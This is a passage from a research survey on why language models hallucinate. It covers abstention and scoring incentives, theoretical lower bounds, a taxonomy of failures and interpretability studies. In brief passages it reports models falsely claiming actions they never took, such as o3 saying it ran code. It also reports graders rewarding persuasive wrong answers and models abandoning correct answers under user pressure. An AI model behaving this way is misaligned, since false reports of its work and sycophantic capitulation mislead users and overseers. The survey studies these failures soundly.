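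Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tried to separate the possible causes using 12 versions of four small open models. At a target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the stricter target slightly lowered abstention. Abstention therefore depended mainly on the prompt's wording, and the target had little effect.

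Moon also gave the models *p*, the probability that a candidate answer was correct, and asked them to either give that answer or abstain. The small models still barely took the target into account, so lacking *p* can't be the whole explanation. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better on this task but hardly adjusted to the target when choosing whether to give their own answers.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured GPT-4o's confidence and found that it tracked the error rate closely (a correlation of −0.97 across confidence bands). Confidence also predicted when GPT-4o would abstain, and its effect was about ten times that of question difficulty or the other factors considered. Moon used such signals with some success by having a separate program, rather than the model, decide whether to answer. The program compared each model's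 adjusted confidence with the target and withheld answers that fell short. It answered 46% of questions at a target of 0.5 and 4% at 0.9, and at 0.5 it clearly outscored the models' own decisions. The adjustment didn't always transfer. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the program scored worse at a target of 0.75 than it would have by answering nothing.

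These results weaken the case for the open rubric as a ready-made test, at least for small models. They weaken the argument about incentives less. Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess from the way developers reward them, and a model shaped by right-or-wrong grading may well ignore a penalty that appears only in its prompt. These results don't settle whether training with penalties would fix this. For now, an evaluator who reports a high abstention rate should also vary the target, since Moon's models abstained nine times in ten without following the target.

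### What users reward

Users can give models an incentive to guess, as leaderboards do. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30% of their queries. Xing calls this a conservative estimate based on the 2025 paper, but the paper has no such figure for user queries. Its nearest number is a hypothetical in which 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data.

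The figure is probably too high for everyday use. Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score on AA-Omniscience this autumn, abstains on roughly a third of that test's questions, which are far more obscure than what most people ask. But the underlying worry is reasonable. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), a study of how users respond to refusals, found that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy. Users may suspect that an answer is wrong and still prefer it to a refusal. Participants also did not seem to infer that a system that sometimes refuses is more selective about what it answers. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but made no significant difference when they were frequent.

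The drawbacks of abstention may also affect some users more than others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that abstention made users with low perceived expertise less willing to accept the system's advice. These may be the users who most need protection from confident errors, although the result doesn't show whether the advice they turned down was good.

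None of this refutes the claim that models guess because guessing is rewarded, but it suggests that customers also reward guessing, in which case new leaderboards alone won't be enough. Kalai and colleagues only partly address this. They concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a developer still has to choose how cautious the model should be by default. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the differences.

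Xing's other objection is that estimating uncertainty can take more computation, because a model may have to generate several answers to each query. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment does need three calls to the model instead of one. OpenAI replies that a model can need less computation to determine that it can't answer than to answer correctly. For example, a small model that can't understand Māori can decline a question in Māori. That example is too easy, because the hard cases are those where a model has a little relevant knowledge. Xing's objection is nonetheless weaker for models that already abstain without a second call, as GPT-5 Mini often does.

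### Bad graders and long answers

The derivation assumes that the grader marks every answer correctly. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones, even in mathematics. If a grader accepts a share *f* of wrong answers, answering scores better on average than abstaining whenever *p* exceeds (*t* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). At a target of 0.75, accepting one wrong answer in ten lowers the break-even point only to 0.72, but accepting four in ten lowers it to 0.58, which makes guessing worthwhile again on the question with a 0.6 chance. In practice the grader's mistakes won't be random. If it accepts wrong answers more often when they are long and persuasive, training on its grades will encourage long, persuasive answers.

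Disagreements over what counts as an abstention also matter more once wrong answers are penalized. For one of Moon's models, a grader that judged the content of replies counted 20% of them as abstentions, while a rule that looked for an explicit abstention in the first sentence counted 1%.

Long answers fit the argument least well. A wrong date in the middle of a biography is not obviously a guess, as a wrong answer to an exam question might be. The 2025 paper counts a response with any falsehood in it as an error, although it grants that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Taken literally, this rule leads to bad results. The ten-claim answer described earlier, with 5% of claims false, has only about a 60% chance of being free of errors, so at a target of 0.75 the model should refuse to write it. Most readers would rather have the biography with its doubtful claims left out. Scoring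 each claim separately would reward that, but the grader would then have to check every claim and guard against padding. The remedy is much more fully worked out for short questions than for the long documents that people increasingly ask models to write.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects more broadly that hallucination follows from the structure of transformers, the type of network behind these models, and that incentives can change only its outward expression. Santosh Vempala, OpenAI's co-author at Georgia Tech, says that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination. The two positions partly address different problems, since a model that says "I don't know" may still lack the knowledge but hasn't told the user anything false.

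### Who has changed the scoring, and what should follow

Some evaluations had adopted penalties for wrong answers by late 2026, mostly tests of factual recall. AA-Omniscience has used the net score since its launch, and Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as another example of its use. It is unclear whether any of the ten surveyed benchmarks has added a penalty to its main score, and the *Nature* version repeats the 2025 survey without updating it. Announcements often report only accuracy even for SimpleQA, which OpenAI designed to count abstentions separately. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's launch of Gemini 3 as an example.

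If models guess because guessing is rewarded, hallucination rates should drop soon after the incentives change, even if the models know no more than before. The lowest conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience fell sharply over the past year, which fits that timing. But the best models also learned more over the same period. And OpenAI, whose researchers made the argument, released a flagship model in November that still answers wrongly more often than it abstains.

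Tests of o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, the two small OpenAI models compared earlier, provide cleaner evidence. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran each model on SimpleQA twice, once with no mention of scoring and once with an instruction never to abstain.

| | o4-mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong, scoring not stated | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Right, told never to abstain | 20.2% | 21.8% |
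| Wrong, told never to abstain | 79.3% | 76.7% |

When both models have to guess, they answer about the same number of questions correctly, so the advantage of the newer one, GPT-5 Mini, comes from declining to answer more often. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When told to guess, it gave about 62 more answers per hundred questions, and only about six of them were right.

This is almost exactly the pattern the view predicts, except that nine of the ten benchmarks in the June 2025 survey still gave no credit for abstaining when OpenAI released GPT-5 Mini that August. Evidently, a developer can cut guessing before the public leaderboards change if it accepts losing a few points of accuracy. OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it changed the rewards in training, so although the comparison shows that errors can fall without new knowledge, it doesn't show that incentives caused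 the fall. The view would be hard to defend if developers trained and ranked their models with penalties for several generations and errors still fell only as fast as knowledge grew.

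## The view that some hallucination cannot be removed

Rewarding a model for abstaining can teach it to decline a question, but can't teach it a birthday that never appeared in its training data. Some researchers conclude that no amount of effort will reduce hallucination below a certain rate. They offer proofs from statistics and the theory of computation, and some philosophers add that language models are indifferent to truth. The proofs are valid under their assumptions, and the dispute is over how closely those assumptions match chatbots in actual use.

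### Facts seen once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered facts that follow no rule. In their example, a woman named Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday because the restaurant had good reviews. A model that predicts text well should assign a fairly high probability to sentences of this kind, because people often write them. But if the model generates one itself, the sentence will almost certainly be false, because there are far more possible lunches than people have actually eaten.

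How often this happens depends on how many facts the training data left out. Kalai and Vempala estimate this from the share of facts in the data that appear exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Removing one item from the data leaves the rest without its fact only if that fact appeared once. The share seen once is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact from the same source will be new.

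They then assume that the model is calibrated. Calibration here concerns how often a model generates a statement, not the confidence it attaches to an answer. Roughly, groups of statements must turn up in the model's output as often as they do in real text. (How strict this is depends on how finely one groups the statements, as *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) notes.) A calibrated model must generate unseen statements about as often as fresh text would contain them, and it has no way to separate the few true ones from the many false ones. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data,

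hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training set is large. The proof assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, that all unseen claims are on average equally likely to be true, and that the model writes without a prompt.

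### From generating to classifying

OpenAI's 2025 paper, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, derives a more general bound by comparing two tasks. One is writing a valid statement. The other is sorting statements into valid and invalid, where half the test cases come from real text and half are random picks from all the possible errors. Any language model can do the sorting, by labelling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. If *V* is the number of valid statements, then

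error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − *V*/*E* − δ

where δ is the difference between how much of the model's own output clears that threshold and how much real text does.

If the sorter accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above 1/*E*, so the model generates such falsehoods at least as often as they appear among the random errors. If the sorter rejects real text, that text falls below the threshold, and by the definition of δ almost as much of the model's own output must fall below it too. There are only *V* valid statements, each with a probability of 1/*E* or less, so at most *V*/*E* of that output can be valid and the rest is error. Adding these two amounts of error gives the bound. The factor of 2 comes from true and false cases each making up half of the test.

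Pretraining tends to make δ small. It minimises a loss that measures how badly the model predicts real text, and if δ were large, scaling some of the model's probabilities up or down would lower that loss. This fits OpenAI's data on GPT-4, whose probabilities on a multiple-choice exam matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

Some errors that this bound covers are unrelated to missing facts. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. To continue "She was completely out of" or "He was completely out of", it must choose between "her" and "his" using only the words "out of", so it gets at least half of such cases wrong. This minimum error rate comes from the model's design, so more training data wouldn't lower it, but a model that used more of the preceding words would avoid these errors.

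### The birthday example

Birthdays are the simplest case of a fact with no pattern. For questions of this type, OpenAI's 2025 paper gives a bound that allows for prompts and for "I don't know" as a valid reply:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *n*)/√*n* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, the share of the *n* training examples that give the only answer to their question anywhere in the data. *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. Kalai and his colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get almost down to this level, with an error rate of at most *s* − *s*/(*E* + 1) + 13/√*n*. If 20% of birthday mentions are singletons, the formulas give these limits:

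| Birthday mentions in the training data | Lower limit on errors, if δ is zero | Upper limit for the best calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The paper summarizes this as an expected error rate of at least 20% on birthday facts, which slightly overstates the theorem but is close enough for a large training set.

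The 20% singleton rate counts mentions rather than people. Suppose the training data mentions birthdays 1,000 times, with 800 mentions spread over 50 celebrities and one mention each for 200 other people. Those 200 are four-fifths of the people but account for only 20% of the mentions. The model need not get any of their birthdays wrong, since it may have memorised them all. But their number indicates how many other people the data missed, and the model will invent birthdays for those missing people. The error rate applies only if users ask about people in the same proportions as the training data mentions them. The minimum error rate would be much higher on a test full of obscure people.

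### How models get below the floor

A model can avoid this bound in several ways, most of which Kalai and his co-authors point out. Kalai and Vempala write that their result should not "be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable". OpenAI's 2025 paper has a section headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", meaning models with pretraining but no post-training. The paper describes a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system never hallucinates, but it is badly miscalibrated because its output looks nothing like ordinary text. The bound allows for this miscalibration through δ.

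Post-training can also reduce hallucination by giving up calibration. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the data, which in some cases halved the hallucination rate. Whether miscalibration helps depends on its direction, however. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that a training method that limits the influence of any single example miscalibrated models in a way that increased hallucination.

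The bound also does not apply to facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala note that most academic papers appear repeatedly, on authors' websites and in indexes, so there is no statistical need for a model to invent references. There is also no statistical need for arithmetic errors, because arithmetic follows rules. They suggest limited model capacity as another possible cause of fake references, and recommend letting the model consult a database of facts, even one built entirely from its own training data. The theorem therefore never implied that most fake references were unavoidable, and their near-disappearance from the latest models is not evidence against it.

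Miscalibration can't reduce the errors of a model that has to answer every question. If a person's birthday is absent from the data and nothing else hints at it, any guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, however the developer adjusts the model's probabilities. If a fifth of the questions concern such people, even a model with perfect memory will get 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of all its answers wrong. This version of the floor needs the fewest assumptions. A model can get below it only through search, abstention or more complete training data.

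### New statements and limited memory

Two theorems from 2026 extend the statistical argument. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, dropped the assumption of calibration and considered only how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data, which they call its innovation rate. If at most one in 365 unseen statements can be true, and the data doesn't indicate which, then on average at least 99.7% of a model's new statements will be false. Collecting more data doesn't change this. One of Kalai and Vempala's earlier bounds weakened as the training set grew, which had left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

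The theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that the training data gives no clue about which new statements are true. That isn't so in arithmetic, where a model can easily add two numbers correctly even if it has never seen them together. The definition of a fact is also narrow, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true. The theorem is convincing for facts like someone's birthday or what they had for lunch, but it doesn't apply to reasoning, where a model can work out new truths from old ones.

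Das and Srivastava also tested the idea on very simple models, which were trained on 2,350 customer reviews and predict each word from the previous one to six words. The more new text these models produced, the more often people and language models judged that the output could not be a review. These judgments measured whether the text resembled a review, not whether it was true, and Das and Srivastava say it remains unclear whether the pattern holds for modern language models. They suggest that feedback on a model's output could reduce hallucination even if the model keeps producing new text.

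Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider facts that the model did see in training. They imagine a model with perfect data that only has to recognise those facts and reject every other claim. They prove that even then, if the facts are random and memory is limited, the best use of the memory under a standard training loss is to give the same high confidence to every true fact and to some false claims. With *b* bits of memory per fact, the share of false claims that get this confidence is 1/2^*b*, which is a quarter at two bits and about one in a thousand at ten. Since these claims have the same score as the facts, no confidence threshold can reject them without also rejecting every fact.

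This is the most serious challenge to the idea that abstention solves the problem, because a model has to remember what it knows in order to abstain on the rest. Experiments support it, at least on a small scale. Guo and Li trained tiny networks to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and in each case some false strings scored as highly as true ones. They also fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3.5-2B, on 10,000 book numbers or made-up identity numbers. The information it stored was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its level of error, and pretraining didn't noticeably improve the trade-off.

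The same mathematics shows that a model can accept far fewer false claims if it forgets some true facts. With ten bits of memory per fact, a model that accepts every true fact also accepts one false claim in 1,024. If it may reject half of the true facts, Guo and Li's formula for yes-or-no decisions allows it to accept only about one false claim in four million. That is a large loss of knowledge, but it shows that the limit is on combining full recall with few errors, and a developer can choose between them. If the number of possible claims grows without limit, a model could avoid accepting any false ones only by having unlimited memory or rejecting every claim. Retrieval avoids the problem because the facts no longer have to fit inside the model.

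### The argument from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion with a diagonal argument, the technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. They consider a list of models that a computer could generate, and number both the models and all possible questions. They then define the correct answer to question 1 as anything other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as anything other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

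A small change to the argument makes each model err infinitely often. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model numbered up to and including that question's number, then model 20 is wrong on question 20 and every question after it. The list can also contain just one model. So for any computable model, there is a computable set of correct answers on which it errs infinitely often, whatever its architecture, training data or prompts. Xu and colleagues add that self-checking therefore can't eliminate a model's hallucinations.

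The proof's weak point is that it constructs the correct answers out of the models' own answers, and it doesn't show that questions about birthdays or court cases behave this way. Xu and colleagues reply that their formal world is part of the real one, and they list some real problems that no program can always solve, such as deciding what follows from what in first-order logic, a standard language for mathematical statements. This is a good reason to check a model's logic, but it doesn't explain why a chatbot gets a dissertation title wrong. They also acknowledge that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their theorem about all computable models doesn't apply to those that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database.

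Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it matters in practice. They mainly argue that a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still give wrong answers extremely rarely. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. If a model is wrong on every question after the 20th, users will get a wrong answer only about once in a million questions.

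Suzuki and colleagues prove that, for any set of correct answers, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero if the training data is accurate and plentiful enough. The method in the proof is a program that memorises every question and answer it sees and returns a blank for any other question. For questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet, their formula requires more than 10^30 examples. They acknowledge that this is impractical and don't recommend the program. Their point is only that when hallucination causes trouble in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limit shown by the diagonal argument. On this view, an engineer who can't reduce hallucination any further has reached the statistical floor, which comes from facts missing from the training data.

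That reply seems right, and more recent work on computability doesn't overturn it. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers systems that may abstain. A standard system of arithmetic can prove some statements and refute others. No program that always finishes can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on all others. A program that searches for proofs would eventually answer all the provable and refutable statements correctly, but it would run forever on some other statements. An abstaining system can therefore avoid hallucination completely, but only by leaving some answerable questions unanswered. Imamura says that the result does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

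*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies error rates in an abstract task. An algorithm sees examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of strings, and has to produce new strings that belong to it. For some collections of possible languages, the algorithm can eventually stop making errors. These include every countable collection, meaning one whose languages could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. For other collections, errors must continue at some minimum rate, and for at least one, no rate below 100% is achievable. Errors are therefore unavoidable only in mathematically exotic cases, and none of these gives a percentage for a chatbot.

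### Indifference to truth

The view also has a philosophical version, which doesn't depend on any theorem. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that chatbots produce "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that shows no concern for truth. They say developers build these systems to produce text that resembles human writing, and the same process produces both true and false answers. In their view, calling the false ones hallucinations wrongly suggests that something unusual happened. They are more tentative about whether a chatbot also misleads people about what it is doing, since that may require intentions.

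*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply on a Springer Nature website, objects that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies to agents and that ChatGPT isn't one. It argues that the danger comes from systems that simulate expertise without a logical basis for it. Hicks and his co-authors had partly anticipated the objection about agents. They grant that a rock doesn't care about truth either, and nobody would call it a bullshitter, but they think ChatGPT is different because its output looks like a series of claims about the world.

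Even if the three philosophers are right about the word "bullshit", a model's indifference to truth doesn't imply that some hallucination must remain. A thermometer is indifferent to truth and can still be accurate to a tenth of a degree. The philosophers accept that a bullshitter can do better than chance. Their description also fits a model that has only been pretrained better than one that developers have gone on to train to give correct answers. GPT-4o's confidence, for instance, closely tracks how often it is wrong. That doesn't mean GPT-4o cares about truth, but developers can use this link when they try to make it more accurate.

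Researchers can test one practical consequence of the argument. Hicks and his co-authors expected little from connecting chatbots to databases, because a system built to sound convincing would use the database to sound more convincing. If they are right, retrieval should leave a large share of errors in place even when the documents contain the correct answer.

### What the view predicts

The defensible form of this view, which is narrower than its slogans, predicts a minimum error rate on rare facts for any closed-book model that always answers. That minimum is about the share of questions that ask for arbitrary facts the model never saw or had no room to store. The view predicts no particular minimum for a model that can decline to answer or look things up, although such a model will leave some questions unanswered or depend on its sources.

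Any minimum error rate can fall, because better training data leaves out fewer facts and a larger model can store more of them. A falling error rate therefore doesn't refute the view. On SimpleQA, for example, Gemini 3 Pro gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5 Mini did when it had to guess, so any minimum on that test for models that always answer is well below GPT-5 Mini's error rate.

This flexibility makes the view hard to test on commercial models, because outsiders rarely know what is in the training data. Researchers can test it properly by writing arbitrary facts, such as birthdays for invented people, and controlling which ones a model sees. If a closed-book model then did much better than chance on the facts the researchers held back, that would be strong evidence against the view.

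## The view that hallucination is several problems

Some researchers think "hallucination" names several failures with different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, filling gaps in the training data would lower the minimum error rate on questions about birthdays, but it wouldn't stop a model from misreporting a document the user has just supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* takes this view of hallucination. HALoGEN, a benchmark described in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), distinguishes errors of recall, errors in the source knowledge, and fabrication.

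| What goes wrong | Example | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | A song released after its training data ends | More data, retrieval or abstention |
| It learned the fact but can't recall it | Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club | Time to reason, or training that improves recall |
| It treats a familiar name as a known answer | A paper by a well-known researcher | Better judgment of which questions it can answer |
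| It accepts a false premise | A question about the feathers of cats | Training to challenge the question |
| It misreports a document | A vaccine approval that becomes a rejection | Checking each claim against the text |
| It reports an action it never took | Code it had no means of running | Comparing the report with a log |

A model can also learn a falsehood, such as a popular myth, and repeat it every time. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates these persistent errors from answers that are plausible but random. One mistake can involve several failures. *HalluClear* (2026), which studies agents that operate computer screens, found that perception errors, such as seeing a button that isn't there, often occur with reasoning errors.

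### Missing facts and unrecalled ones

A model that never learned a fact and a model that can't recall it may give the same wrong answer, so accuracy alone can't tell them apart. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two failures using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the passage, in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it got every version right more than half the time.

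The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. But they couldn't recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately, or 11–12% even when they could reason first. Obscurity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the obscure facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones.

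The two failures also responded differently to remedies. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Increasing model size mainly improved storage. As Google's open model Gemma 3 grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the share of facts it hadn't stored fell from 85% to 23%, and a larger share of its remaining errors came from failed recall.

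Missing facts seem to explain few of leading models' errors about the contents of Wikipedia. They may explain more errors about obscure material, such as strangers' birthdays. The storage test is also lenient, because a passage of about 100 words can narrow down the possible answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that a model could guess.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, made a similar distinction with a simpler test. They put each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B in up to 30 wordings, with various instructions and settings. If the model answered any version correctly, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". The term comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If the model answered no version correctly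 and never expressed doubt, they called the error a confabulation, a narrower meaning than most authors give the word. About 62% of errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations.

They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that rely on signs of the model's uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

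The gap is large, but it may be a difference of degree. Gemma answered a typical semantic illusion correctly in only about one wording in six, and Llama in about one in eight, so some of the successes may have been lucky guesses. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 comparisons, which also suggests that rewording a question often just gives the model another random chance at the answer. Someone who thinks hallucination is one problem could reply that models learn some facts more weakly than others, and that the weakly learned ones are harder to recover.

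### When a name seems familiar

Whether a model answers or declines depends partly on whether it recognises the name in the question. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 using sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. They treated a basketball player, film, song or city as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. One pattern was active on familiar names, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on unfamiliar ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine". The same two patterns distinguished known from unknown names across all four types.

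The researchers then altered these patterns. Strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the smallest Gemma 2 model refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could even make it refuse a question about a famous player. Strengthening the "known" pattern made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, but reduced refusals only slightly across all the questions. The effects were weaker in the two larger models. Both patterns come from pretraining, so post-training seems to have built refusal on an existing ability to recognise names.

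In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced a similar circuit, a group of internal features that act on one another, in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its "can't answer" features are active by default when a user asks a question, and they push the model towards an apology. Familiar names suppress these features. The model therefore answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for the Batkin question, the model named a sport apparently at random.

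This circuit helps explain some fabricated citations. When the researchers asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which Karpathy didn't write. It declined to name a paper by a less famous researcher. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to weaken the "can't answer" features, although the model had no reliable answer. When the researchers suppressed the "known answer" features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too.

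Teaching the model Karpathy's publications would fix that answer, but teaching it a little about many more people could make the same mistake more common. A better remedy would make recognition depend on the question as well as the name. But the circuit is only part of the explanation. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan, and the researchers had to push features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects.

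### False premises, documents and actions

A model can also state a falsehood because the user's message contains one, even if it has learned the relevant fact. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured how readily models give up correct answers. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed a false answer on it over up to four turns, with growing insistence and finally an appeal to authority. Of the eight small models, Llama 3.2 3B had the most questions that met this standard, 313, and adopted the false answer on 96% of them. Qwen 3.5 9B had 287 and adopted the false answer on 55%.

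Llama could often still give the right answer after being argued out of it. The researchers took 46 cases in which it had given way and asked the question again. With the whole conversation still in view, it answered correctly 16 times. When they replaced the conversation with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement, it answered correctly 42 times. The same change didn't clearly help the Qwen and DeepSeek models. The problem may also now be mainly limited to small models, since Queen and Zou found that recent models had largely stopped abandoning right answers.

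Errors in handling supplied text can have opposite causes. In Bang and colleagues' example of a document that places the Olympics on Mars, a model that answers "Paris" has relied on its training instead of the document. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which a model accepts false claims about Marie Curie from its prompt. Training a model to rely more on supplied text should prevent the first error but would probably make the second more likely.

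Mixing up the two standards also distorts measurement. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) found that labels based on faithfulness to a reference text often count correct answers as hallucinations because the answers contain extra detail. Removing that detail cut the share of correct answers mislabeled this way from 52.9% to 23.2%. A method that only shortened answers could therefore appear to reduce factual errors.

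Researchers know least about why models report actions that never happened, as when o3 claimed to have run code. The models may be imitating what people write after doing the work, and a grader who sees only the report may reward it. Giving a model more knowledge wouldn't help much, but a developer can check its report against a record of what the system did.

### New facts that damage old ones

Teaching a model new facts can make it wrong about facts it already knew. This can happen during fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller set of examples that developers routinely use to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models hallucinated more as the share of new facts in their fine-tuning data increased.

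In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned small models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they already knew before fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 93% and then fell by about 15 percentage points as the models learned the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed stable.

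Fine-tuning on invented facts made a model forget real ones when the invented names resembled real names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning the same thing about "Loc_fcfb42" had no such effect, and even a million facts about random codes of this kind caused almost no forgetting. If fine-tuning had used up the model's memory, or taught it to answer even when it lacked the information, the random codes should have caused forgetting too.

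The remedy, self-distillation, is just as specific, because it can only protect what a model already knows. It penalises the model for drifting from its own earlier predictions. This reduced the loss from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. On a more realistic set of training instructions, it reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7.

### The case for a single cause

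Gao and colleagues offer the most direct evidence that different failures share a cause. They recorded the activity of neurons, the small units that make up a network, while six models answered trivia questions. A simple classifier trained on this activity needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same classifier also worked on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes the medicine "volor pri octacap". For Gemma 3 27B, it was right 84% of the time on trivia, 72% on biomedicine and 96% on the invented things. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, it was right only 43% of the time on invented things, worse than a classifier using randomly chosen neurons.

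The researchers then turned these neurons up and down. Turning them up generally made models accept more false premises, follow more misleading text, give in more often to a user's objections and comply with more harmful requests. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to go along with the user, and that guessing is one form of it. If so, a single remedy might reduce several kinds of hallucination.

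However, on the test with misleading text, they count a model as improved when it follows the supplied passage less. A faithful summary has to follow the passage, even where the passage is wrong. An adjustment that made a model less likely to accept users' claims could therefore increase hallucinations about documents.

Later studies support the classifier more than the explanation. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, confirmed that a few neurons can predict errors in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. But when they repeated the selection on three sets of questions, no neuron was selected in all three. In 19 of the 22 selections for Gemma, the chosen neuron closely tracked others, so the method may have picked somewhat arbitrarily among many that carry the same signal. Switching off the nine neurons selected for Gemma on trivia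 questions lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Extra refusals could explain some of that fall, but the result gives no evidence that removing these neurons makes a model more truthful.

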